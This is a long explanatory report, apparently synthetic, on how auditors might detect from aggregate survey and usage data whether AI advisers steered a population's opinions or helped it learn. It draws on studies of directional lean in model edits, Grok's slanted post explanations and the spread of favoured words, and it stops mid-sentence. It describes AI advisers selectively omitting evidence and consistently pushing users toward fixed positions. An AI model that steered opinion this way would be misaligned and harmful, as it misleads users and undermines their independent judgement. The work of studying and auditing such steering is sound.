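# Population-Level Statistical Signatures of Steered Collective Opinion

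## Steering, learning and what can be seen from outside

Many people now ask AI systems about questions of fact and value before making up their minds. If enough people do this, the systems can shift what a whole population believes. They can do so by giving people evidence and arguments to weigh, or by pushing everyone toward a position the systems would have pushed whatever the evidence. Researchers who study population-level signatures try to tell from aggregate data which of these happened, without reading individual conversations.

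Suppose a country has argued for a generation about whether to build new nuclear power stations, and half of its adults are in favour. Two years later, four in five are in favour, and most of the remaining opponents have gone quiet. Over the same two years, most of the population has started asking AI advisers about energy and many other subjects. An auditor wants to know whether the country learned something or the advisers steered it to this view. She has quarterly opinion surveys that also record how often people use an adviser, monthly regional usage totals from the companies, and whatever people have posted or printed in public. She also has two hundred of the many millions of conversations, which users agreed to hand over.

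"Adviser" here means an AI system that people consult on questions of fact or value, or that edits or explains what they read and write about such questions. "Exposure" is how much a person or group uses the adviser or sees content it shaped. Someone who never uses a chatbot still has some exposure if he reads posts that his neighbours edited with one.

### The long reflection

The problem matters most for the long reflection, a proposal defended by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. They have argued that humanity, once it is reasonably safe from extinction, should spend a long time working out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible with the universe's resources. According to the EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Long reflection*, Ord has in mind "centuries (or more)" and MacAskill perhaps a million years.

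In a 2018 interview, Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill said the role of AI systems in it should be to do moral philosophy and give people arguments, while people kept the judgement about right and wrong or handed it over very gradually. He thought it would be reckless to tell the machines to find out what is right and then do it. He also hoped that very well-informed people with that much time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and said that a failure to converge would make him more doubtful that one exists.

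So agreement is supposed to carry information, but it carries very little if the advisers would have produced it regardless of the arguments. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay MacAskill co-wrote, is more doubtful that people would converge at all. They may rely on differently trained advisers, start from different intuitions and follow different procedures for reflecting, and some ideas may spread because they are contagious, not because they are right.

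The long reflection may never happen. MacAskill himself called it very unlikely, and critics such as Robin Hanson object that eliminating extinction risk already requires the large, irreversible decisions that the reflection was meant to consider first. But the auditor's problem doesn't depend on the reflection. OpenAI alone reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

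### Why nobody can read all the conversations

The most obvious reason is volume. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. Reading one day's messages at ten seconds each would take nearly 870,000 people an eight-hour shift. A long reflection would produce far more to read. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces an interview in which MacAskill pictured ten billion people debating for 10,000 years.

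Privacy also limits what researchers can study. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) points out that removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous, since even sparse text can be enough to identify its writer. Researchers with access therefore tend to avoid working directly with the text. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of chats with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, the researchers ran automatic classifiers over the conversations, worked only from the classifiers' outputs and other metrics, and reported only aggregates over more than 200 users. Outsiders have less to work with, typically aggregated company data such as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which covers how often people use the product, for what range of tasks and in which regions. Writing about recommender systems in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note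 that studying a deployed system usually requires the owner's permission, and that owners rarely give it for research that might embarrass them.

AI models can already do some of the reading. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) used AI assistants to extract usage patterns from a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, without human reviewers reading the raw text. This works well for finding out what people talk about, but it is less obviously suited to finding a slant, because the model reading the conversations may have the same slant as the model that took part in them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal et al., 2026) found largely similar biases across models from different developers, possibly because the models learned from much the same internet text.

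Their work also shows why a reader of single conversations might notice nothing. In their opening example, a user drafts a post saying that AI might be useful for personalising education and presses a button marked "Improve my post". The revised post urges readers to embrace AI for every student. It is livelier than the draft, it isn't false, and the user publishes it. Tsirtsis and colleagues then had nine language models draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics, explicitly instructing them to preserve the original's voice and meaning, and scored each text's stance before and after on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). On most topics the models still moved the average stance in a consistent direction.

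Suppose, for illustration, that the adviser's edits raise support for nuclear power by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across edits. This lean can't be detected in a single edit. Over two hundred edits the standard error is about 0.011, so the lean is still less than two standard errors from zero. Over ten thousand edits the standard error falls to about 0.0015, and the lean is about 13 standard errors from zero. The auditor's two hundred conversations are therefore too few, even if each included a clean measurement of the user's opinion before and after, which chats seldom provide.

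And suppose she did establish the lean beyond doubt. An adviser that faithfully reports the evidence will also lean, toward whatever the evidence supports.

### The counterfactual test

Steering, whether or not anyone intends it, means moving a population's opinion toward a position that the adviser favours and would have favoured whatever the evidence and reasons were. Collective learning is a change of opinion that happens because of evidence or reasons and would have gone another way had these been different. The test is whether opinion would still have ended up in the same place if the evidence had pointed the other way.

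In the nuclear case, support rose from 50% to 80% over two years, during which new reactors may have come in on budget. Suppose the same country, with the same advisers, had instead seen its reactors run late and over budget, giving equally strong evidence against nuclear power. The country learned if support would then have fallen to 20%, but the advisers steered it if support would still have risen to 80%.

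Most real cases will lie in between. Say support in the imagined country would have reached 60% on bad news. Opinion then rises 30 points on good news and 10 points on bad news. If good and bad news of equal strength push equally hard, the part of the movement that doesn't depend on the evidence is the average of the two, 20 points, and the part that does is half the difference, 10 points. So two thirds of the actual rise doesn't depend on the evidence. The advisers didn't necessarily cause that share, because other forces can also move opinion regardless of reasons. Forethought notes that the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and that most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. An auditor who has ruled out learning still has to show that the adviser caused the rest of the movement.

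The test is harder to apply to pure questions of value. Reactor costs could easily have been different, but if cruelty is wrong, it is hard to describe a world in which it isn't. For such questions, it helps to read "reasons" as the arguments people actually encountered. The test is then whether the population would have noticed and reached a different view if the main argument for the winning view had contained a serious flaw, or if someone had found a much better argument on the other side. A population that learns would at least sometimes have done so.

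### Influence without steering, and steering without intent

A good physics teacher changes her pupils' beliefs in the same direction, and the better she teaches, the more they agree with her. She influences them without steering them, because she would have taught something else if the experiments had come out differently. This distinction affects which baseline to use when judging an AI system. Carroll and colleagues explain why one shouldn't compare people with their earlier selves: people change without being manipulated, and many of the changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps its users informed. Some researchers instead estimate the "natural shifts" that would have happened without the system. This is a better baseline, but it measures influence rather than steering, since the teacher's pupils would also know less physics without her. Only a comparison with what she would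 have taught given different evidence distinguishes her from someone who recites a doctrine.

Steering also differs from manipulation, at least as most writers define it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses that word only for influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. An adviser can steer using only sound arguments. For example, it might look for ten true points in favour of nuclear power, and it would have found ten in favour no matter how badly the reactors had performed. It can even steer people toward the truth, if its fixed position happens to be correct. But those people would hold the same belief if it were false, and nothing in the process will correct them when the evidence changes.

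A lean can also arise without anyone wanting it. Carroll and colleagues describe how a system can pick up manipulative habits from the human writing it learns from, or from training that rewards clicks and approval, without its designers planning it. The same routes could produce a fixed lean. A lean can also come from an instruction whose author may have had a different aim. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined the feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts, and found that Grok supported pro-life posts on abortion more readily than pro-choice ones. They traced this to a general guideline about challenging mainstream narratives. Without that guideline, neither of their two measures of bias was statistically significant. Whether X wanted that result makes no difference to the counterfactual test.

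### Four signs

The auditor can't rerun the two years with different reactors, but she can look through her data for traces that steering might leave. There are four obvious candidates.

Opinion may converge unusually fast, as when a dispute that hasn't moved for a generation ends in two years. The range of opinion may narrow, so that people who were spread between strong support and strong opposition bunch around one position, though different measures of this don't always give the same result. Shifts may follow exposure, with heavy users of the adviser or regions that adopted it early moving first or furthest. Dissenting groups may disappear, so that the anti-nuclear associations, once a recognisable minority with their own newspapers and friendships, shrink or dissolve into the majority.

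All four signs would also appear if the country had simply learned that reactors can be built cheaply. Good evidence can settle a question quickly, bring people's views closer together and shrink the losing side, and people who ask about the question get the evidence first. A sign is therefore useful only to the extent that it accompanies steering more often than learning. This report uses "signature" to mean a pattern in aggregate opinion data that is more probable under steering than under learning. It is not yet clear which of the four candidates qualify.

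### What a sign is worth

Probability theory has a simple way of keeping score. The auditor starts with prior odds, meaning how likely steering was compared with learning before she looked at the data. She then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the pattern if opinion was steered divided by its probability if people learned:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

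Suppose that 1 population in 20 is steered and the other 19 learn, and that some sign appears in 80% of steered populations and 40% of learning ones. The prior odds of steering are 1 to 19, and the likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2. After seeing the sign, the auditor has odds of 2 to 19, so her probability of steering rises from 5% to 2/21, or about 9.5%.

Counting cases shows why this probability is so low even though the sign appears in four out of five steered populations. Of 1,000 populations, 50 are steered, and 40 of those show the sign. The other 950 learned, and 380 of them also show it. The auditor's population is therefore one of 420 with the sign, of which only 40 are steered.

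Making the sign more sensitive hardly helps. If it appeared in every steered population, the ratio would rise to 2.5 and the probability of steering to 11.6%. If it instead appeared in only 4% of populations that learn, rather than 40%, the ratio would be 20 and steering would be slightly more likely than not. How often honest learning produces the same pattern therefore matters most. Surveying more people won't change that rate, since a bigger survey only makes the auditor surer that the sign is present. The sign's absence is also evidence. In the original example, it has a ratio of 20/60, or one third, and lowers the probability of steering from 5% to about 1.7%.

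The 1 in 20, the 80% and the 40% are assumptions, because nobody has a register of steered populations from which to count them. An auditor who thinks that half of all populations are steered will conclude from the same sign that the probability of steering is two in three. Several signs together can be stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on whether they are independent.

There are three main views about what such evidence can show. The most hopeful is that a small bias repeated across millions of exchanges leaves a regular, directional trace in aggregate data, which an auditor who knows what to look for can find. A sceptical view is that steering and learning produce the same aggregate patterns, so an auditor can't tell them apart with any number of surveys and usage totals. The third is that the auditor should ask what best explains the agreement, and trust it to the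 extent that people came to hold the position because of the reasons for it rather than the adviser's bias.

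## The case that aggregate patterns can expose steering

People change their minds about nuclear power for thousands of unrelated reasons, such as a power cut, a film or an argument with a relative, and in a large population most of these changes cancel out. An adviser's lean pushes everyone who uses the adviser in the same direction, so its effect remains in the average. A lean that no user would notice can therefore still move the average far enough for a survey to detect.

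Suppose opinions lie on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the auditor surveys a new sample of 10,000 people each quarter for two years, nine surveys in all. The standard error of each average is 0.25/√10,000, or 0.0025, and the standard error of the difference between the first and last averages is √2 times that, about 0.0035. If the average has risen by 0.01, the rise is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a change that large about once in 200 tries. If the rise was steady, a straight line fitted through all nine surveys puts it about 3.9 standard errors from zero.

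Averaging removes only errors that are independent from one person to the next. If the polling company rewords its question in a way that adds 0.01 to everyone's answer, surveying ten million people will only measure that error more precisely. A good year for reactors also shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. The surveys can therefore reveal a small common shift but not its cause, and the auditor also needs to know from another source which way the adviser leans.

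### Measuring the lean

Tsirtsis and colleagues show that an outsider can measure this without seeing anyone's conversations. For the editing experiment described earlier, they took human-written texts from two public datasets. One contains single-sentence arguments on eight topics, including nuclear energy, and the other contains tweets on six topics. Both cover abortion. The researchers had the nine models, from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, turn the arguments into posts and improve the tweets. They worded each request three ways and collected five responses to each wording.

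To score the texts, they built five classifiers for each topic. Each classifier converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures whether that embedding is closer to the average for human texts labelled "in favour" or for those labelled "against". A weighted average of the five gives a score between 0 and 1. On human texts, the combined score fell on the correct side about 90% of the time for the arguments and 87% for the tweets. The lean on a topic is the average score after editing minus the average before, estimated with a statistical model that accounts for repeated use of the same texts and prompts.

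When gemma-3-12b-it, a Google model, improved the tweets, it moved them toward "in favour" on five of the six topics and toward "against" on atheism, and all six shifts were statistically significant. Results for the other models were similar, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant lean. The five topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the lean isn't simply partisan. Part of it may be that the models write more enthusiastically than people do.

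These figures leave out posts that changed sides, since users are unlikely to publish a post that contradicts their view. Such reversals were common, and most went in the direction of the lean. On nuclear energy, gemma-3-12b-it turned 27% of the arguments against it into posts that scored as favourable, but only 0.5% of the arguments in favour into posts that scored as hostile. For OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the figures were 11% and 1.6%. Some of these reversals are probably classifier errors, but errors alone would produce such a gap only if they were very lopsided.

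The auditor can't get the same information by asking the adviser for its opinion. Across models and topics, the opinions models stated when asked correlated only moderately with the lean of their edits (r = 0.41). On atheism, the models' stated opinions were favourable, but their edits to people's posts leaned against it.

Other researchers have found a common direction with a different method. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and three commercial models revised the same 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, given the same expert feedback. The students' revisions were small and changed the essays' meaning in different directions, while the models' revisions were large and mostly changed it in one direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. In one example, a student had concluded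 that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar changed the conclusion to say that America wasn't ready until it could introduce them efficiently "to truly reap their advantages".

Neither result shows what users do with such edits. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' experiment, classifiers did all the scoring, and no users decided whether to accept the new text. To check the scores, the researchers told a model to hold conservative or liberal views, and its edits shifted in the expected directions.

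### Auditing a live feature

The same approach works on a product that people already use. X publishes the instructions behind "Explain this post", the Grok feature described earlier, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate it. They selected 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts and asked for five explanations of each. Each explanation contained three claims, and another language model classified the resulting 1,170 claims as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

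When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated the support bias, which is the probability that a claim supports a pro-life post minus the probability that it supports a pro-choice one, at 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38). The opposition bias, which is the probability that a claim opposes a pro-choice post minus the probability that it opposes a pro-life one, was only 0.04.

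They then removed X's four guidelines for a good response one at a time. The guideline about challenging mainstream narratives accounted for 0.20 of the support bias, and no other guideline significantly increased both measures. An auditor outside the company could therefore identify the lean, its rough size and one of its causes. But the posts were from 2016 and covered one topic, and the audit measured only what Grok wrote, not whether readers believed it.

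### From edits to a population

To estimate what such edits might do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard model of opinion change. In the original model, each person starts with an opinion and, in every round, forms a new one by averaging his starting opinion with the opinions of the people he listens to. The weight on his starting opinion, λ, is his stubbornness. Someone with λ = 1 would never change his opinion, while someone with λ = 0 would adopt the average opinion of the people he listens to.

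The extension puts an AI system between the neighbours, so that each person sees edited versions of what the others think. In the simplest case, an edit turns an opinion x into

m·x + (1 − m)·ν

where ν is the pull point, the position toward which an adviser draws the opinions that pass through it. (Tsirtsis and colleagues call it the neutral point.) The strength of the transformation is 1 − m. If m is 0.8, each edit moves an opinion a fifth of the way to the pull point. A person's opinion after each round is then

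λ·(his starting opinion) + (1 − λ)·m·(his neighbours' average opinion) + (1 − λ)·(1 − m)·ν

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the three weights are 0.30, 0.56 and 0.14. The adviser acts like an extra neighbour who has a little influence on everyone and never changes his opinion.

The adviser's eventual influence is larger than 0.14, because the neighbours have been reading edited posts too. Their opinions also mix starting opinions with the pull point, so after enough rounds the 0.56 is split between those two sources in the ratio 30 to 14. At equilibrium, the pull point has a weight of 0.14/0.44, or about 32%. A single edit gives it a weight of only 20%, so the network multiplies the edit's effect by about 1.6.

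The general formula for the average opinion is

shift at equilibrium = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × one-off bias

The one-off bias is the average change from editing everyone's starting opinion once, without further discussion. If the population starts at an average of 0.50 and the pull point is 0.80, the one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.06. The multiplier is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6, so the average settles at about 0.595. In the auditor's surveys, this rise would be about 27 standard errors.

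The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that all posts go through the adviser, and that everyone has the same total influence. Under these assumptions, the network amplifies the bias only in some cases. At m = 0.8 it does so only if λ is below about 0.44, and with λ at 0.6 the final shift is about 0.6 times the one-off bias. The multiplier is largest for weak edits. With λ at 0.3, it approaches 2.3 as the strength of the edit falls toward zero, although the shift itself also becomes very small. This supports the case for looking at aggregate patterns, because discussion most multiplies the biases that are hardest to see in a single conversation.

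Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations with more realistic assumptions. They used a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users with 1.8 million follower links, replaced the simple formula for an edit with curves fitted to gemma-3-12b-it's actual edits, and let only some users adopt the tool. With 60% of users adopting it for posts on abortion, average opinion always moved in the direction of the lean. It moved furthest when users weren't stubborn and starting opinions were almost evenly balanced, with the lean favouring the smaller side. Across all settings, the shift was at most 8.9 times the one-off bias, though this ratio can also be high because the one-off bias is low.

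This effect on a population has been simulated, but nobody has observed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the edits but assumed how stubborn people are and how much they listen to one another. They say that measuring the effect directly would require a large user study on a real platform. Nobody in the model receives new evidence about abortion or nuclear power, so the model can show what steering might look like but not how learning from such evidence would differ.

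In the simulations, average opinion tended to shift more on topics where the edits leaned more, which suggests a test. The auditor could measure the adviser's lean on 13 topics in advance and predict which way opinion will move on each. If opinion on each topic were equally likely to move either way, and the topics moved independently, all 13 predictions would come true by chance about once in 8,000 tries. But the adviser may lean toward whatever the evidence supports, in which case people who learned from that evidence would move in the same directions.

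### A precedent: the spread of favoured words

Researchers have detected language models' influence on a whole population from aggregate data alone, though on its vocabulary rather than its opinions. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. For each of 26,657 words, they calculated the share of abstracts containing it in each year, using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict each word's share in 2024 and compared that with the actual share. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted, and the share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted.

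World events also change vocabulary, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis for earlier years. In 2021, at the height of the pandemic, 190 words exceeded their threshold for excess use, and nearly all were subject-matter words such as "respiratory" or "remdesivir". In 2024, 454 words exceeded it, nearly all of them style words. By counting abstracts that contained at least one of a set of these style words, they estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. Two sets with no words in common gave estimates of 13.6% and 13.4%.

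A follow-up, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), explains why the true figure was probably much higher. For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33%. Since that 33% would have contained the word anyway, the extra 17 percentage points must come from the other 67%. Models therefore edited at least 17/67 of the abstracts, or about 25%. With a well-chosen set of words, almost every edited text contains at least one of them, so the lower bound is close to the true share. In simulated data where the true share was known, the method was off by less than two percentage points.

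The method gives 31% for abstracts in 2024 when applied to 1.2 million open-access papers. By December 2025, 89% of papers showed signs of model involvement somewhere in the main text. For that figure, the researchers extended a 2018–2022 trend by three years. They acknowledge that the projection becomes less reliable with time, since people may start copying the models' words or avoiding them. They take some reassurance from surveys of scientists, including one from mid-2025 in which over 70% said they used language models for help with writing.

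### From writing to speech

A word in a published abstract may have come straight from a model without entering the author's own vocabulary. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that "underscore" was the most frequent of the models' favoured words in full papers, and suggested that many authors leave it in because it sounds suitably academic. Researchers have studied speech to find out whether people have picked up the words themselves. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found early signs of the models' vocabulary in about 1,000 talks at machine-learning conferences, but speakers often read such talks from a script.

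Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech and used it to select 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation, about 737,000 hours. They measured how much ChatGPT overuses each word by comparing human texts with versions that GPT models had edited. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control. It combined words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses into a mixture whose frequency had closely tracked that of "delve" before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

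In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate (95% interval 22% to 63%) between 13 and 18 months after the launch. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, while use of the word fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier, false launch dates and found no comparable rise in these words after any of them.

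Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then dropped below the estimate, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in the general sample. By then the press and social media were treating the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. The increases for other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", lasted. "Underscore", which is very common in papers, became less common in speech.

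A smaller study offers similar but less certain evidence. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared episodes of the same 17 podcasts from before and after 2022, about 22 million words in total. Of 20 words that models favour, 14 became more common and six less common. The average increase was statistically significant, while 87 synonyms showed no significant change overall. But two of the favoured words, "crucial" and "realm", fell significantly, and the researchers leave open whether AI caused the changes.

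Yakura and colleagues therefore added a preregistered experiment with 496 people. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one randomly chosen word from each of several pairs of synonyms, for instance "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

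### What an arbitrary marker can show

These studies succeed largely because the words are arbitrary, meaning that no evidence or argument about the subject would lead people to adopt them. No discovery in biology gives researchers a reason to write "delves" 28 times as often. "Remdesivir", by contrast, became common because doctors tried the drug against COVID and researchers needed to write about it.

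As the earlier arithmetic showed, a sign's value depends mostly on how often it appears without steering. For vocabulary, researchers can measure this by counting words in older texts. Kobak and colleagues found that between 2013 and 2019, no word of any kind exceeded its predicted share of abstracts by more than one percentage point. A five-point jump in a word like "potential" is therefore very unlikely to be ordinary drift. Fashion could still cause a sudden change, but it would have to spread the same words as ChatGPT and start at about the same time. Random assignment rules out fashion as an explanation in the experiment.

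Support for nuclear power isn't arbitrary in this way, because people have reasons for it. Good news about reactors would raise support with or without an adviser. Nobody can use a century of surveys to count how often opinion moved 30 points because people learned something, since that would require knowing which shifts came from learning.

A speaker also loses nothing by picking up a new word and has no earlier position to defend, so people who adopt "mug" after a short game may not adopt a view on energy policy as readily. In the network model's terms, stubbornness may be much higher for opinions than for synonyms, in which case the same lean would shift opinions much less.

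The auditor could still look for arbitrary details in the way people argue. If supporters of nuclear power all over the country began citing the same little-known Korean reactor, in the same unusual phrase, soon after the adviser started doing so, that would be good evidence that their arguments came from the adviser. But it wouldn't show that the adviser was steering them, because the same pattern would be just as likely if the adviser were reporting the evidence faithfully and would have argued against nuclear power had the reactors gone over budget.

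## The case that steering and learning look alike in aggregate

If a faithful adviser and a biased one would both have spread the citation of the Korean reactor, the likelihood ratio is 1, and it stays 1 even after the auditor has found a million copies. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that no amount of the available kind of data could distinguish the two explanations. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 30 can't work out what they are by measuring the total more precisely.

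Sceptics think that an auditor with surveys and usage totals usually cannot tell steering from learning. Their case draws on results from statistics and economics about belief and influence in general, so its strength depends on how much of each result applies to AI advisers.

### How people who disagree can learn to agree

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who start with different beliefs and then see the same endless stream of evidence. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out its condition, called absolute continuity. In its two-sided form, neither person rules out anything the other thinks possible, however much they disagree about how probable it is. If this holds and both update by Bayes' rule, each should be certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink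 to zero.

Suppose half the country are doubters, who give a 20% probability to the claim that reactors can be built cheaply, and half are supporters, who give it 80%. Both groups then see reports on new reactors. A favourable report is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and an unfavourable one is half as likely. Each favourable report therefore doubles everyone's odds and each unfavourable one halves them, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Six more favourable reports than unfavourable ones multiply the odds by 2⁶, or 64. The doubters' odds in favour of the claim rise from 1:4 to 16:1, and the supporters' from 4:1 to 256:1.

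| Surplus of favourable reports | Doubters | Supporters | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| 2 | 50% | 94.1% | 44.1 points |
| 4 | 80% | 98.5% | 18.5 points |
| 6 | 94.1% | 99.6% | 5.5 points |

The doubters end up more confident than the supporters were at the start. If the claim is true, two in three reports will be favourable on average, so it takes about 18 reports for favourable ones to outnumber unfavourable ones by six. That many could easily arrive within two years. Opinion then converges quickly, its range narrows and the dissenting group disappears, without any steering. If people heard the reports from their advisers, the change would also have followed exposure.

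An adviser can produce the same table from evidence that supports neither side. Suppose nine of the 18 reports were favourable and nine unfavourable, and the adviser passed on all the favourable ones but only three of the unfavourable ones. People who thought these 12 were the full record would again see a surplus of six favourable reports and end up at 94.1% and 99.6%. An adviser that always left out enough unfavourable reports to reach that surplus would be steering people, but the survey results would look the same as when people learn.

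These people have updated correctly, but from a false assumption about where their evidence comes from. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes the general problem. When none of the possibilities a person considers is exactly right, Bayesian updating tends to favour the one that best fits the data, which may still be far from the truth about what they care about.

The theorem also does not specify how quickly opinions merge, and how far they seem to have merged depends on the measure used. In QuantEcon's simulation, two people who start out expecting a coin to land heads 11% and 89% of the time watch 600 flips. Their forecasts for the next flip then differ by only about one percentage point, but the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event involving future flips is still 0.23, down from 0.99.

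The condition on priors is also more restrictive than it sounds. In *Genericity of Nowhere Weak Merging*, Miller and Sanchirico argue that pairs of priors that merge are the exception among all possible pairs, and they criticize theorists for presenting such conditions as if they ruled out only a few perverse cases. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proves a version of the result in which either the two forecasters converge or the evidence discredits at least one of them.

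Shared evidence can even push rational people further apart. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe two polling experts and an election in which two parties each choose between two candidates. When both experts learn who won the primaries, one lowers his probability that the first party will win the election from 42% to 33%, because he thinks it has picked its weaker candidate. The other thinks it has picked its stronger one and raises hers from 58% to 67%. Two people move apart like this whenever, given their own assumptions, the evidence counts against a claim for the person who thought it less likely and in favour of it for the person who thought it more likely. Nielsen and Stewart also find that, under a slightly weaker condition than Blackwell and Dubins's, people should be certain that they will either reach a consensus or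 polarise, but not certain which.

A country that has learned something may end up with no dissenters or with two hostile camps. The auditor therefore can't treat surviving dissent as proof that the majority learned honestly, or the disappearance of dissent as proof that somebody steered opinion.

### Why group averages can't separate following from a shared cause

Suppose the auditor finds in regional surveys that support rose by 30 points in some towns and not at all in others. People in the towns that changed may have responded to the same cause, such as a nearby reactor that opened on budget or an adviser that all the local employers adopted. They may also have adopted one another's views.

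Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, recount how the economist Charles Manski asked in 1993 whether data can show how strongly people's behaviour depends on their group's average behaviour, when it also depends on other things about them. In general, the data can't show this without strong assumptions about the form of the relationship, and sometimes not even then. Economists call this the reflection problem. Someone who didn't know how mirrors work couldn't tell, from watching a man and his reflection move together, which of them was leading.

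A simple version needs one line of algebra. Say each person's support rises by

b × (the average rise in his town) + c

where c is the push from the shared cause, in points, and b is how far people follow their neighbours. Taking the average over the town gives

average rise = c / (1 − b)

A rise of 30 points fits b = 0 and c = 30, where nobody follows anyone, but it fits b = 0.5 and c = 15 or b = 0.9 and c = 3 equally well. Surveying more towns of the same kind makes the auditor more certain that the rise is 30 points, but it doesn't show which pair of values produced it.

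She wants to know which it was. If b is 0, the shared cause moved people by 30 points on its own. Strong evidence about reactors might do that, but a slight lean in an adviser's answers could not. If b is 0.9, a push of 3 points was enough, and that might have come from a lean that no user noticed.

### Why friends agree

Shalizi and Thomas show that knowing who is friends with whom usually doesn't solve the problem either, even though it lets the auditor check whether people change their minds after their friends do. In their example, two friends, Ian and Joey, both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. But they may also have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or met through a love of roller-coasters that comes from the same taste for thrills. They may also both have jumped because the bridge was collapsing.

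Homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, causes the most trouble when it works through a trait that nobody has recorded. Suppose half the population likes new technology and half distrusts it, but no survey asks about this. In any year, 80% of those who like technology favour nuclear power, as do 20% of the others, and nobody's answer affects anybody else's. Four in five friendships are between people of the same type. Then someone whose friend was in favour last year has a 61% chance of being in favour this year, compared with 39% for someone whose friend was against. Homophily alone produces this 22-point gap, which looks like influence.

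Your friend's answer last year is a clue to his type, which is a clue to yours because you are friends, and your type predicts your answer this year. Shalizi and Thomas prove that this connection remains even if the auditor adjusts for your own earlier answer, brings a third person into the comparison or assumes that all the relationships are linear. They also discuss a study that matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 recorded characteristics before comparing them. Even matching on that many can't remove the effect of a characteristic that isn't among them.

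Other researchers had proposed a test that uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so Joey's past behaviour should predict Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which people had a hidden trait and no influence on one another, and found the same asymmetry. They propose measuring the hidden traits, or at least the part of them that shapes either people's behaviour or their choice of friends.

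People also choose their advisers. Someone who likes new technology may both consult a chatbot more often and come to favor nuclear power sooner, whatever the chatbot tells him.

### Moving rational people without moving their average belief

Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily protect people from a biased source or make the bias visible. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in 2011 with a model they called Bayesian persuasion. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must report the result of his investigation truthfully, but he chooses the kind of investigation, and the judge knows his choice.

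Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. With no investigation the judge acquits all of them, and with a perfect one he convicts 30. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three sevenths of the innocent ones, which is another 30 people. The judge now sees 60 incriminated defendants, knows that half of them are guilty, and convicts them all. He is certain that the other 40 are innocent. His average belief in guilt across all the cases is

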